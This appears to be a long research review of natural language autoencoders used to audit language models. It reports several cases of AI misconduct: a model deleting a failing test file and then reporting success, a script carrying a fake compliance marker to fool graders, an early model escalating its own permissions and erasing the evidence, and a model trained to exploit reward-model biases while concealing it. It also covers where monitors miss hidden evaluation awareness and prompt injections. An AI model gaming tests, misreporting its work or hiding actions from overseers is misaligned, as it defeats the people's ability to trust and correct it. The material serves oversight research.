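On the blackmail test, the readings showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own text did. This was the only evaluation where the model openly mentioned a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and the readings must have missed the awareness in some of them.

Part of the reason is sampling. The responses ran to thousands of tokens. If the remark about a test took up 1 percent of a response, 50 random tokens would all miss it about 60 percent of the time ($0.99^{50}\approx0.6$). But the group also looked at tokens right next to such remarks, and the readings there didn't mention a test either. That is more troubling, because the model had just written about a test or was about to. So an auditor can't conclude that a transcript is free of evaluation awareness just because the readings show none.

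Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners, gives two examples of conversations that the model's text took at face value but that readings from the start of its replies described as tests. In one, a simulated user seemed to be considering suicide. In the other, a simulated user who claimed long experience of meditation asked the model about its consciousness. The readings described the model as "being systematically evaluated against a rubric" in one conversation and called the other a "sophisticated manipulation test".

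Both conversations were tests, so the readings were right, but examples picked for publication can't show how often that happens. An auditor would also want readings from real conversations on the same subjects, because a verbaliser that labelled every discussion of suicide a safety test would have been right here too.

### Whether the suspicion affects behaviour

Anthropic tested whether unspoken suspicion affected both models' behaviour during its behavioural audits, in which an investigator model invents users and situations for the model under test. It subtracted three directions related to evaluation awareness and measured how much misbehaviour increased.

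Steering moderately increased misbehaviour in an early version of Mythos Preview, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's experiments on Opus 4.8, unprompted deception and important omissions also became more common. Often the model noted a problem while reasoning but left it out of its final answer.

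The Opus 4.8 result is harder to interpret, because steering at this strength made the output worse in general. Control vectors unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased misbehaviour, though by less. Some of the effect therefore comes from steering with any vector. The rest of the effect is a good reason to want to know whether a model suspects a test, even when it doesn't mention the suspicion.

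### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work, and the model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. The written reasoning reveals this when it mentions the grader. The Mythos Preview card describes two training transcripts where the model wrote nothing about grading, but grading came up in the readings.

In one case, the instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts. The model still relied on macros, but its script began by setting a variable called `No_macro_used` to true, and no later line made use of it. Readings at the variable's tokens described it as a "compliance marker" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Other readings contained speculation about which file restrictions the grader would check.

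The readings describe a motive that the written reasoning left out. But a careful person could have guessed that motive from the script, and so could the verbaliser, because a script that uses macros has no honest reason to include a variable indicating that it doesn't.

In the other transcript, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, and the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success on the five tests without mentioning the deletion. The system prompt had stated that most of the reward came from making the tests pass, but the model never wrote about grading. Right after the deletion, the readings included worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". References to a grader appeared in the readings at about 10 percent of the tokens.

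Anthropic looked for the same content with a sparse autoencoder. It found features for knowingly breaking rules and for harmful or illegal actions, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned that feature, which may be true. It still trusts the readings because there were so many of them, but the same mistake can recur across a transcript. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did in either transcript.

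The odd-number task from the steering experiments does include such a test. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number when the system prompt has no formula that rewards even numbers. When the prompt included the formula, the readings mentioned the reward and a possible alignment test, and described the model as still deciding between odd and even.

Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the readings and steering the model with the difference made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated this ten times with fresh readings. So the content of these readings has some influence on the answer. Nobody has shown this for the macro script or the deleted test.

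Outsiders have no easy way to check the result, because the behaviour does not appear in the public version of the model and changes with small details of the prompt and even with numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model. The researchers suggest that such fragility is to be expected in a toy setting.

### How common is it?

Anthropic tried to measure Opus 4.8's unspoken reasoning about graders on a large scale. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and used an NLA to read 50 random activations in each. A Claude classifier then picked out readings that reflected reasoning about a grader or scoring rubric. About 5 percent of the episodes had such a reading even though neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned grading. Some of these readings came from ordinary code or text written for a user.

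A second classifier flagged 0.5 percent of all episodes as ones where the model seemed to be adapting its work to game the grader. That figure includes episodes where the prompt itself discussed grading, and Anthropic thinks many of those may be fairly harmless.

Anthropic calls the evidence preliminary and doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates. It thinks 5 percent could be too low, since 50 tokens are a small part of an episode. The figure could also be too high, because a few stray readings across that many episodes would be enough to produce it, and the card gives no error rate for the classifiers. Running the same pipeline on transcripts with no grader would be a useful control. The 5 percent is also an average over training, so it may not apply to the finished model.

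Bazzani and Mossing cite a case from the Mythos Preview audit that may be more serious than these. An early version of the model found a way to give itself higher permissions and then removed the evidence. The readings described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look innocuous.

Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated and its reasoning about grading did not always appear in its written reasoning. Anthropic also found that the written reasoning was denser and had more jargon than that of earlier models, so an overseer would have trouble following even what was written down.

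### English prompts, Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain the switch, because references to Russian appeared in the readings before the word "vodka" came up, and the reply was still in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

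The group then examined five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted mentions of each language in the readings. The language of the reply appeared persistently, well before the model began to write in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so a general tendency of the NLA to mention foreign languages can't explain the pattern.

The readings described a user who was writing in English but whose first language was "really" Russian. This suggested that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. From such data, the model would have learned to guess a user's native language from faint clues and reply in it. The researchers later found such data.

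This is the most convincing of Anthropic's cases because the readings led to a correct prediction about something outside the model. It also shows an advantage of open-ended readings over activation oracles. An auditor would have had to think to ask an oracle whether the user seemed Russian, and the question itself might have biased the oracle's answer toward yes.

Anthropic's summary goes a little further than the paper by stating that the faulty data caused the switching. To test that claim, one would retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops.

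The group also used readings to investigate a maths problem where Opus 4.6 kept calculating 24 and then writing 48. They already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer, and they report that the readings helped them trace the behaviour to the model's training data. The readings contributed less here than in the language case or the case of the misreported tool result, where the hypothesis itself came from the readings.

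### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the audit involving the invented Oxford study, the researchers knew the right answer because Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to give answers that reward models would score highly. Reward models score answers during training in place of a human judge.

The model was first trained on synthetic documents about a paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which listed 52 biases that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

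An auditor that asks for an omelette recipe and gets one with chocolate has found a quirk. To succeed, it also has to find the root cause, which is that the model knows quirks like this exploit documented errors in reward models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier published audit. In every run, it could talk to the model. Depending on the run, it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the training data. The NLA and the sparse autoencoder were both trained only on generic text, not on the synthetic documents.

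Anthropic reports that the auditor found the root cause in 12 to 15 percent of runs when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read activations across the response and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

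A success rate of 15 percent is low, but an auditor can try again. At 13 percent per run, five independent runs would have an even chance of at least one success ($1-0.87^5\approx0.50$). But in a real audit, the auditor would not know which of the five reports was correct and would have to test each explanation.

Adding an NLA still raised the agent's success rate when the agent could search all of the training data. But when it could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the synthetic documents, it did well without an NLA and gained nothing from adding one. It would search for "reward model" and find the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data did worse than those limited to the first stage, because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there. A developer that still has its training data should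 therefore search all of it, including the early part, before turning to an NLA.

### Why the sparse autoencoder did not help

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably raise the success rate in any configuration. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The agent could use it to confirm a quirk but not to find what the quirks had in common.

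This is probably because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may have no entry for a concept that is rare or absent in its training text. In an earlier version of this audit, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the synthetic documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful one worked mainly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

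The NLA had an advantage here because its own weights held some knowledge of the Oxford study. The group deliberately started it from the audited model, as a company auditing its own model would. The comparison therefore reflects this advantage as well as the difference between plain text and a dictionary of features. It also doesn't show how well an NLA would do if it started from a model without that knowledge.

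The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found features for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often named specific biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have earlier work to guide them, and could choose the later layer and miss the motive.

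The scoring also affects how much the success rates mean. The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier audit's rules had undervalued. They needed some change like this, since an agent without access to the training data can't cite it, but they adjusted the rules on only 22 hand-graded reports before freezing them. NLAs helped the agent find the motive but didn't significantly increase the number of quirks it found.

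### Knowledge that Qwen3-8B cannot report

In all of these cases, the model could have put the information into words but didn't. Bazzani and Mossing instead looked for facts that the model can't state reliably even when asked. In their tests, Qwen3-8B identified an author's age, native language or historical period better from readings than from the document itself.

The collections contained 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers whose first language was one of nine.

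The comparison was somewhat uneven. Qwen3-8B saw the document once as plain text, but it got eight readings from each of four to eight positions, up to 64 for one blog post. Some of the advantage could come from having so many separate attempts at a description. A stricter comparison would also give the model 64 of its own summaries of the document.

The pair's test of fabrication looks more like an audit. They wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that were impossible because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the tasks in which Qwen3-8B reliably invented the missing information and didn't admit it. A judge then decided whether readings from the invented passage showed that the model had made it up, counting phrases such as "mock license records" as evidence. The judge wrongly flagged about 1 percent of transcripts that contained no invention.

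In this test the researchers know what happened, whereas they can't know what the model suspected in the blackmail test. But its results varied so much between NLAs trained from different random starts that Bazzani and Mossing did not use it to compare designs.

Their test of misleading black squares used 438 wrong answers that a square had caused and 438 that it had not. Better NLA designs had not helped on this test. In a simpler test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the readings only had to reveal whether the squares in a transcript marked right or wrong options, which depends on the text, not on what the model would have done without the squares.

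When a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can still be a better source than NLA text from its activations. When small open models judged whether coding agents had cheated, a classifier given the judges' chains of thought caught more of the cheating they had missed than a classifier given the NLA text. The classifier given the NLA text did catch a few cases that the other did not.

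## Where in a response the signal appears

A reading describes one token at one layer, so two readings of the same response can differ considerably. Some content appears before the model writes it. Opus 4.6's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" was readable at the line break before the second line, and references to Russian appeared well before the model wrote any Russian. Other content appears only where the model gives its answer, so an auditor who read a few tokens earlier would miss it.

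### A tool that returned the wrong number

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such transcript. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. Unknown to the model, the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its system prompt included a notice that users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

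The readings suggested that the model had worked out 491 by itself while processing the question, and later used that number instead of the tool's. The readings at the token where it gave its answer also mentioned deception and knowing that something was incorrect, but those at the tokens before the answer mentioned neither. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

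They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. This is good evidence about where 491 came from but little evidence of deception, because a verbaliser given an activation containing two conflicting results might supply that word itself.

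The order of computation supports part of the group's conclusion. A model chooses each token in the forward pass at the previous token, then processes the chosen token in the next pass. If 491 is a single token, the activation there arose after the model had chosen the number, so it can't have caused that choice. But the number was right, and the model misled the user by not mentioning the tool's result. That omission came after the answer token, so an activation there could have influenced it. One could test this by editing the references to deception out of the reading, steering with the difference at that token, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to mention the conflict.

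The lack of such references at earlier tokens is also weaker evidence than it looks. The NLA reads only one layer, and on the blackmail test its readings did not mention suspicions that the model was writing a token or two away.

### An answer the model's own working contradicts

Opus 4.6 seemed to become more frustrated with each attempt at the maths problem where it kept calculating 24 and then writing 48. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this pattern of repeated attempts "answer thrashing". They hypothesised that the model had memorised a wrong answer.

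Here the written reasoning was correct but the answer was wrong, whereas in the Mercury example the reasoning was written to fit the answer. Timing could also help test the hypothesis. If the model had memorised 48, the number should be readable by the end of the question, before any calculation, as 491 apparently was in the tool case. If the error came from the last step, 48 should appear only there. Reading the activations only at the answer could not distinguish these explanations, because 48 would probably show up there either way.

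### Mathematics without written steps

A model that has to answer a maths problem immediately must do all its working inside its forward passes, so the last token before the answer is the obvious place to look for that working. Hu and Greenblatt (2026) read activations only at that token. Bazzani and Mossing describe this test as similar to one of their own.

Hu and Greenblatt used about 900 fairly easy competition problems from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. They tested three open models for which Anthropic had released NLAs: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt gave ten solved examples, stated the problem five times and required an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded each reading on whether it revealed the model's answer, method, intermediate values and any mistake. Gemma solved only 15 percent of the problems and Llama 18 percent,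 so Hu and Greenblatt concentrated on the 123 easiest. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of those.

One of the best readings came from Gemma, on a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the formula for a slope, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2. Most readings were much messier. They often included the model's answer, but mixed in with other numbers and irrelevant methods, so nobody could have identified it with confidence.

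The readings were worst at explaining errors. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, about 3 percent had a reading that hinted at a mistake, and only two had a reading that identified the mistake with reasonable confidence. One of these two problems asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The reading referred to Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them.

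Hu and Greenblatt edited this reading to describe the actual problem, steered with the difference, and Gemma's answer changed to the right one. On 65 problems that looked fixable in this way, steering corrected 11, and steering with the vector from a different problem corrected 10. Apparently the edit didn't have to be about the right mistake, because steering in almost any direction sometimes worked. Opus 4.7 also guessed the confusion about Carmichael numbers from the problem and the wrong answer, without the reading, and the verbaliser could have done the same.

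A verbaliser that recovers roughly what the problem is about and roughly what the answer will be can invent a method connecting them, and this is hard to rule out in general. Hu and Greenblatt found that real readings reconstructed the activations no better than would be expected of text invented in this way. An activation oracle they tried on Qwen3-8B showed the same weakness more obviously. When given activations from the problem text, it wrote out a solution even to problems the model got completely wrong.

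Bazzani and Mossing used a more lenient test. They gave 4,913 competition problems from the MATH dataset to Qwen3-8B and took the activation at the colon of the final "Answer:". The NLA generated five readings of each activation. Claude Opus 4.8 counted a problem as a success if any of the five named a technique that was plausible given the problem and Qwen's answer, such as "using Vieta's formula", which relates a polynomial's roots to its coefficients.

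Allowing five attempts makes a lucky match much more likely. If each reading had a 20 percent chance of naming a plausible technique by luck, at least one of the five would do so on about 67 percent of problems ($1-0.8^5\approx0.67$). A plausible technique also may not be the one the model used. The test is reasonable for its intended purpose of comparing one version of an NLA with another, but an auditor can't use its scores to determine how often a reading reveals the model's actual working.

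A simpler explanation for the poor results is that the model may not have computed the answer yet at the layer the NLA reads. Hu and Greenblatt trained linear probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80 percent of the time. At the NLA's layer, two thirds of the way through the model, they did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35 percent of the time. The probes had little training data, so they may have missed an answer that was already present at that layer.

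Informal experiments on multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B suggest the same. Transplanting activations from one problem into another rarely changed the answer at layer 20, where the NLA reads, but nearly always did by layer 24. Yet readings from layer 20 indicated the coming digit about nine times in ten, while a linear probe at the same layer was right only half the time. The verbaliser may therefore have finished some of the calculations itself. If so, it usually made the same mistakes as the model, since when Qwen was about to write a wrong digit, the readings usually indicated that digit and almost never the correct one.

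### The layer matters as much as the token

For arithmetic, the NLA may read too early a layer. In Anthropic's audit of the model with a hidden objective, a layer could also be too late. Readings from two thirds of the way through the model still contained references to biases such as the one for chocolate, but none to reward models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the layer that worked, just before the midpoint, on nine prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for a three-ingredient omelette. They read only the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. Some readings mentioned the invented Oxford study, including some for the generic prompts. In the audits, mentions of reward-model bias were also most common at this token.

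Previous work also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. Since neither a sparse autoencoder nor an NLA detects the bias there, the later layer may not hold it in a usable form. Plausibly, the model first represents why chocolate is a good choice and then, closer to the output, only that chocolate comes next, but nobody has shown this.

Bazzani and Mossing's demonstration is cleaner because they inserted the content themselves. They added the vector for a concept to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 and checked whether readings mentioned the concept. Their baseline NLA mentioned it more reliably when given the activation from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, the only layer it had trained on. The concept was certainly in the computation from layer 12 onwards, but an auditor who had only the layer-24 readings could have concluded that it was absent.

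No single layer is best for every purpose. An auditor may need a layer before the middle to find a motive, but one close to the end to find the result of a sum. Hu and Greenblatt found that the NLAs for Gemma and Llama still worked to some extent on a few neighbouring layers, but not further away.

### Brief signals and long ones

Content can be readable at only a few tokens or across a whole passage. In Bazzani and Mossing's secret-word test, readings taken at the start of the assistant's turn contained the word far more often than readings taken anywhere else. In their fabrication test, Qwen3-8B invented information that a broken tool had failed to supply, and readings from any token of the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the invention.

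The secret word is sometimes spread more widely. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) read the activations at every token of conversations with similar models built on four other open models. With Llama-3.3-70B, the readings named the secret word at 21 percent of the tokens in the user's message and 15 percent of those in the reply. With Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 24 and 28 percent. In both cases, the word was readable while the model was still processing the question.

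The secret word could not have come from the question, which didn't contain it. Torrielli and colleagues compared models that had different secret words but received identical prompts. Across those shared tokens, 12 to 25 percent of the readings contained the model's own word, and under 3 percent contained another model's word. The NLAs had never been trained on any of these fine-tuned models, so this is also some of the better evidence that readings depend on the activation and not only on the text.

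The length of a signal determines whether it helps to read one average over a window of tokens, as the multiscale NLA does. For a rough calculation, suppose that each activation in a passage of $L$ tokens contains a signal of size $s$, along with unrelated content of size 1 that varies independently from token to token. Averaging over $w$ tokens shrinks the unrelated content to $1/\sqrt w$. The ratio of signal to unrelated content is then

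$$r(w)=\begin{cases}s\sqrt{w} & \text{if } w\le L\\[2pt] sL/\sqrt{w} & \text{if } w> L\end{cases}$$

In the planet question, the black square beside Mercury might affect only its own token, so $L=1$. A 16-token window then cuts the ratio to a quarter of its value at that token. For an invented passage of 64 tokens, the ratio is four times its single-token value with a 16-token window, eight times with a 64-token window, and four times with a 256-token window.

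Bazzani and Mossing's results follow this pattern, although real gains and losses will be smaller because neighbouring activations have a lot in common. The secret word appeared in readings less often as the window widened. Fabrication became easier to detect until the window was longer than the invented passage, and then harder. But they had centred their windows on that passage. An auditor would not know its location or length, and would probably have to try more than one width.

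### Why a signal might appear late

When a signal does not appear until the answer, the simplest explanation is that the model has not computed it before then. The probes on Gemma fit this explanation for arithmetic, at least up to the layer the NLA reads. In the tool case, the model had both numbers before it answered, but it may have compared them only as it wrote one of them down. Models do not compute every signal this late, since the couplet plan came early and a linear probe can sometimes detect an error from the first step of a solution.

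The content may also have been present earlier, at tokens nobody read. Attention lets a model fetch information from an earlier token when it needs it, so the tokens in between don't have to carry it. The attribution graph for the tool case shows that the model stored 491 at the question's tokens and attended to those tokens when it answered. A few readings taken between the question and the answer could easily have missed the number, which would then have seemed to appear only at the end.

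A third possibility is that the activation contains the content, but mentioning it barely improves the reconstruction. At a token in the middle of a file path, most of the activation probably concerns the path, so a suspicion that accounts for little of the variance may be left out of a short reading. Bazzani and Mossing suggested this to explain the falling scores on their maths test. They also point out that some skills develop slowly. The readings kept getting better at naming secret words and injected concepts for most of the training run, so a longer run might be enough for those skills.

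These explanations call for different remedies. If a probe trained on the earlier tokens finds content that is missing from the readings, the verbaliser has missed it. If the probe fails too, the auditor should try other layers and tokens before concluding that the content is absent. For the 491, the second explanation is the most likely, given the graph. Nobody has run such a probe for the references to deception, so any of these explanations could account for why they appear only at the answer.

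The blackmail test at least rules out the first explanation, because the model was about to write down a suspicion that the adjacent readings did not include.

### How often random tokens hit the signal

To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per transcript. Suppose a response has 3,000 tokens and the signal is readable at only 10 of them. The chance that at least one of the 50 falls on those 10 is

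$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{3000}\right)^{50}\approx 0.15$$

So the auditor would miss the signal about 85 percent of the time, even with a perfect verbaliser. If only half of the readings at those 10 tokens mentioned it, the chance of finding it would drop to 8 percent. The auditor would need about 208 readings for an even chance of hitting the span, and about 900 for a 95 percent chance. If the signal extended over 300 tokens, 50 readings would have a 99.5 percent chance of hitting it.

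One evaluation may have a higher rate of test awareness than another because awareness appears in more responses, because it lasts longer within a response, or because the responses are shorter and 50 tokens cover more of each one.

Spacing the tokens evenly guarantees coverage of long passages but doesn't ensure that the readings are informative. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) read activations at eight evenly spaced tokens per transcript and found that the readings mostly described the local text format. A reading at the answer to a follow-up question was at least as informative, and choosing tokens by the model's attention did not help.

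### Choosing which tokens to read

Torrielli and colleagues systematically studied which tokens to read. They had Anthropic's four released NLAs write a reading for every token in four collections of transcripts, 4.7 million readings in all. Two collections contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text the model has to process. Another contains lies and honest answers, and the last comes from the models with secret words. A judge model classified each reading in isolation by whether it was about the threat in question.

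In user messages that contained an injected instruction, relevant readings were 13 to 66 times as common inside the attacker's text as outside it. For instance, a reading partway through a film review described a phrase that probably needed the word "tears" next. Thirty tokens later, inside the injection, the reading described a directive to discard earlier instructions. In lying replies, relevant readings were 8 or 9 times as common as in honest ones, but they still appeared at only 3 to 5 percent of the tokens.

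The group then looked for a way to predict, with little compute, which tokens would give a relevant reading. They computed 13 signals from a single forward pass, including how surprising each token was, how uncertain the model was about the next one, where its attention went, and how large the activation was. As a baseline, they trained a simple classifier using only which part of the conversation the token belonged to (the system prompt, the user's message, the reply or the formatting around them) and how far along it was.

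The baseline had a higher AUC than the best single signal in 12 of 14 pairs of model and collection. Combining two signals improved on the best single one, but when only one reading was allowed per transcript, the baseline still picked a relevant token more often than the combined signal in 11 of the 14 pairs.

The same signal can shift in opposite directions for different threats. An injected instruction is fluent text, so the model tends to be fairly certain of the next word there, while a model that is withholding a word tends to be uncertain where readings of its activations reveal that word. An auditor who assumed the wrong direction would do worse than chance. Some signals also pick out tokens that are unusual for uninteresting reasons. The first token of a conversation typically has an enormous activation that hardly depends on the text, so a rule that selects for large activations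 will choose it.

The next table shows how often an auditor succeeds when reading 5 percent of the tokens, as a percentage of the success rate from reading every token. Success means finding at least one relevant reading, except in the last column, which requires three.

| Collection | Tokens with a relevant reading | Random choice | Choice by place in conversation | Same, three readings required |
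|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 13–25% | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 16–30% | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 68–86% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On Liars' Bench, the collection of lies, choosing tokens by their place in the conversation reached 81.3 percent. Only 1 to 2 percent of the tokens had a relevant reading, so choosing well could improve the result more, but the relevant readings were also easier to miss.

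The Tensor Trust row is weak evidence. Its prompts tell the model to protect an access code, and the judge often counted readings that only showed the model obeying this instruction. Liars' Bench has a similar problem. With Llama, two thirds of the relevant readings came from the system message, and most of those came from system messages that told the model to lie. Anyone with the transcript could have found that instruction without an NLA.

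The first two rows are more encouraging, but the classifier had an advantage that few auditors will have. It learned from labelled readings of other transcripts in the same collection, and within each collection the threat appears in much the same part of every conversation. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens depending on the collection, so 5 percent is about 4 to 13 readings. A coding agent's session can run to tens of thousands of tokens, with many tool calls and no fixed place for misconduct. Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on sessions like that.

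The last column matters because a single relevant reading may be a confabulation, and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable. A sensible compromise would be to use a small part of the budget to find one relevant reading and the rest to read the tokens around it, which would also show how far the signal extends.

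## Turning readings into a warning

An auditor who has chosen which tokens' activations to verbalise gets several paragraphs of text for each transcript. She can read them for one suspicious case, but not for a hundred thousand. To use them as an alarm, she has to turn the text into a number and set a threshold above which somebody investigates.

### From text to a score

One way to turn readings into a warning is to have another language model grade each one. The grader needs a definition of what to look for, and a good one is hard to write, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with evaluation awareness. Auditors would need a different definition for each suspicion, and couldn't write one without knowing what they suspect.

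Counting marker words takes much less compute, but the auditor needs to know the vocabulary in advance. For the model that switched languages, the list was the names of languages. Other lists work less well. A search for "evaluation" would miss the reading about "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" and would flag "careful evaluation of multiple sources", which comes from a reading that showed no awareness of a test. In the audit of the model with a hidden objective, the count of reward-model terms jumped halfway through the NLA's training. The researchers could not explain the jump and suspect it may be noise in the word matching.

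Scores from a grader or a word list are hard to interpret without a matched control, and to build one the auditor has to know what to vary. In the planet question, she would erase the black square only if she already suspected that it mattered. If she reworded the question but left the square in place, both versions could get the same score, and she would learn nothing about the square. The control should also resemble a safety test. Fraser-Taliente's group included user traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts because it looks more like a safety test than ordinary conversation does.

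A forced choice compares a claim with its negation. With an activation oracle, the auditor asks a yes-or-no question and calculates

$$s=\frac{P(\text{No})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

from the probabilities the oracle gives to the two answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used this score with the question "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" on models that deny having a hidden goal. It separated these lies from honest answers about goals the models did not have, with an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00 depending on the model.

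Here the auditor must know which claim to test. She also can't assume that 0.5 is the right threshold. Bauer and colleagues noticed that some oracles tend to answer "No", which would push $s$ above 0.5 for honest answers too.

### Identifying an activation and choosing between claims

An NLA's reading is free text, so a forced choice between claims requires a way to compare the text with each one. Denamganaï describes this as a referential game, a set-up from research on how artificial agents develop a shared language. A speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener has to act on the message. In NLA training, the verbaliser is the speaker, and the reconstructor is the listener and has to rebuild a single activation. In oversight, the listener is a person who has to pick the true account of the activation from a set that includes false ones. The verbaliser trains only for the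 reconstruction game, so it never has to write a message that rules out a rival account.

In Denamganaï's experiment, the reconstructor took the person's place and scored each account $c$ against the real activation $h$:

$$S(c,h)=\cos\big(R_\theta(c),h\big)$$

This is a generous test, because the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser and the score uses an activation that a human monitor would never see. Performance is the share of false accounts $c_1,\dots,c_K$ that score below the true account $c_0$, averaged over conversations:

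$$\text{AUC}_{\text{line-up}}=\mathbb{E}_h\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[S(c_0,h)>S(c_k,h)\big]\right]$$

The bracket after the bold 1 counts as 1 when the true account wins and 0 otherwise. Readings beat accounts of other conversations every time but beat versions with one altered claim only 60.2 percent of the time. In one conversation, the reading made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The altered version changed only "trademark" to "copyright", so it still made eight true claims.

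The geometry explains why the reconstructor distinguishes such a pair so poorly. Its vector typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the vector by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If we treat these angles as distances on a flat surface, the new error is $\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}\approx22.06$ degrees, an increase of 0.06, which matches the average increase Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. A monitor using this score would therefore tend to rank a false account in the NLA's wording above a true account worded differently.

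The altered accounts also identified their activation among 40 candidates 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for the originals. So a reading can match the right conversation and still be wrong about the fact the auditor cares about.

There may be a weak signal for truth. When Denamganaï swapped single words without deliberately making a claim false, the original scored higher in 48 to 51 percent of comparisons, which is chance. For false claims the figure was 60.2 percent, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47 to 73 percent, which includes chance. A better scoring method might also help. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output separated original readings from cosmetically altered ones with an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the cosine, but Denamganaï had not yet tried it on false claims.

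The experiment tested one released NLA, and only on claims that anyone could check against the transcript, so it gives no direct evidence about claims such as "the model suspects a test". But the NLA did not reliably distinguish trademark from copyright, so separate evidence is needed before anyone relies on it for claims they can't check.

### One threshold for every conversation

A forced choice between a claim and its negation needs no threshold, because exactly one of them is true and the monitor picks the one with the higher score. (Trademark and copyright are not quite such a pair, since a question about patents would make both accounts false.) An alarm that looks at one account at a time does need a threshold, and the same one has to work for every conversation. A high line-up AUC doesn't guarantee that such a threshold exists, as these invented scores show:

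| Conversation | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Recipe | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The true account scores higher than the false one in both conversations, so the line-up AUC is 1. But a threshold low enough to accept the true account of the recipe also accepts the false account of the legal advice. If we compare every true account with every false one, the true account scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC drops to 0.75. Denamganaï reports only the line-up AUC, which in effect lets the monitor use a different threshold for each conversation.

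### How often the alarm is wrong

Suppose a grader wrongly flags one reading in 1,000, and a transcript counts as suspicious if any of its 50 readings is flagged. If the errors are independent, the share of innocent transcripts that set off the alarm is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx0.049$$

or 4.9 percent. If the errors tend to occur together in the same transcripts, the share is lower. Requiring two flagged readings would reduce it to about 0.12 percent, but would also miss more signals that are readable at only a token or two. It would help less if the verbaliser repeated the same mistake at neighbouring tokens.

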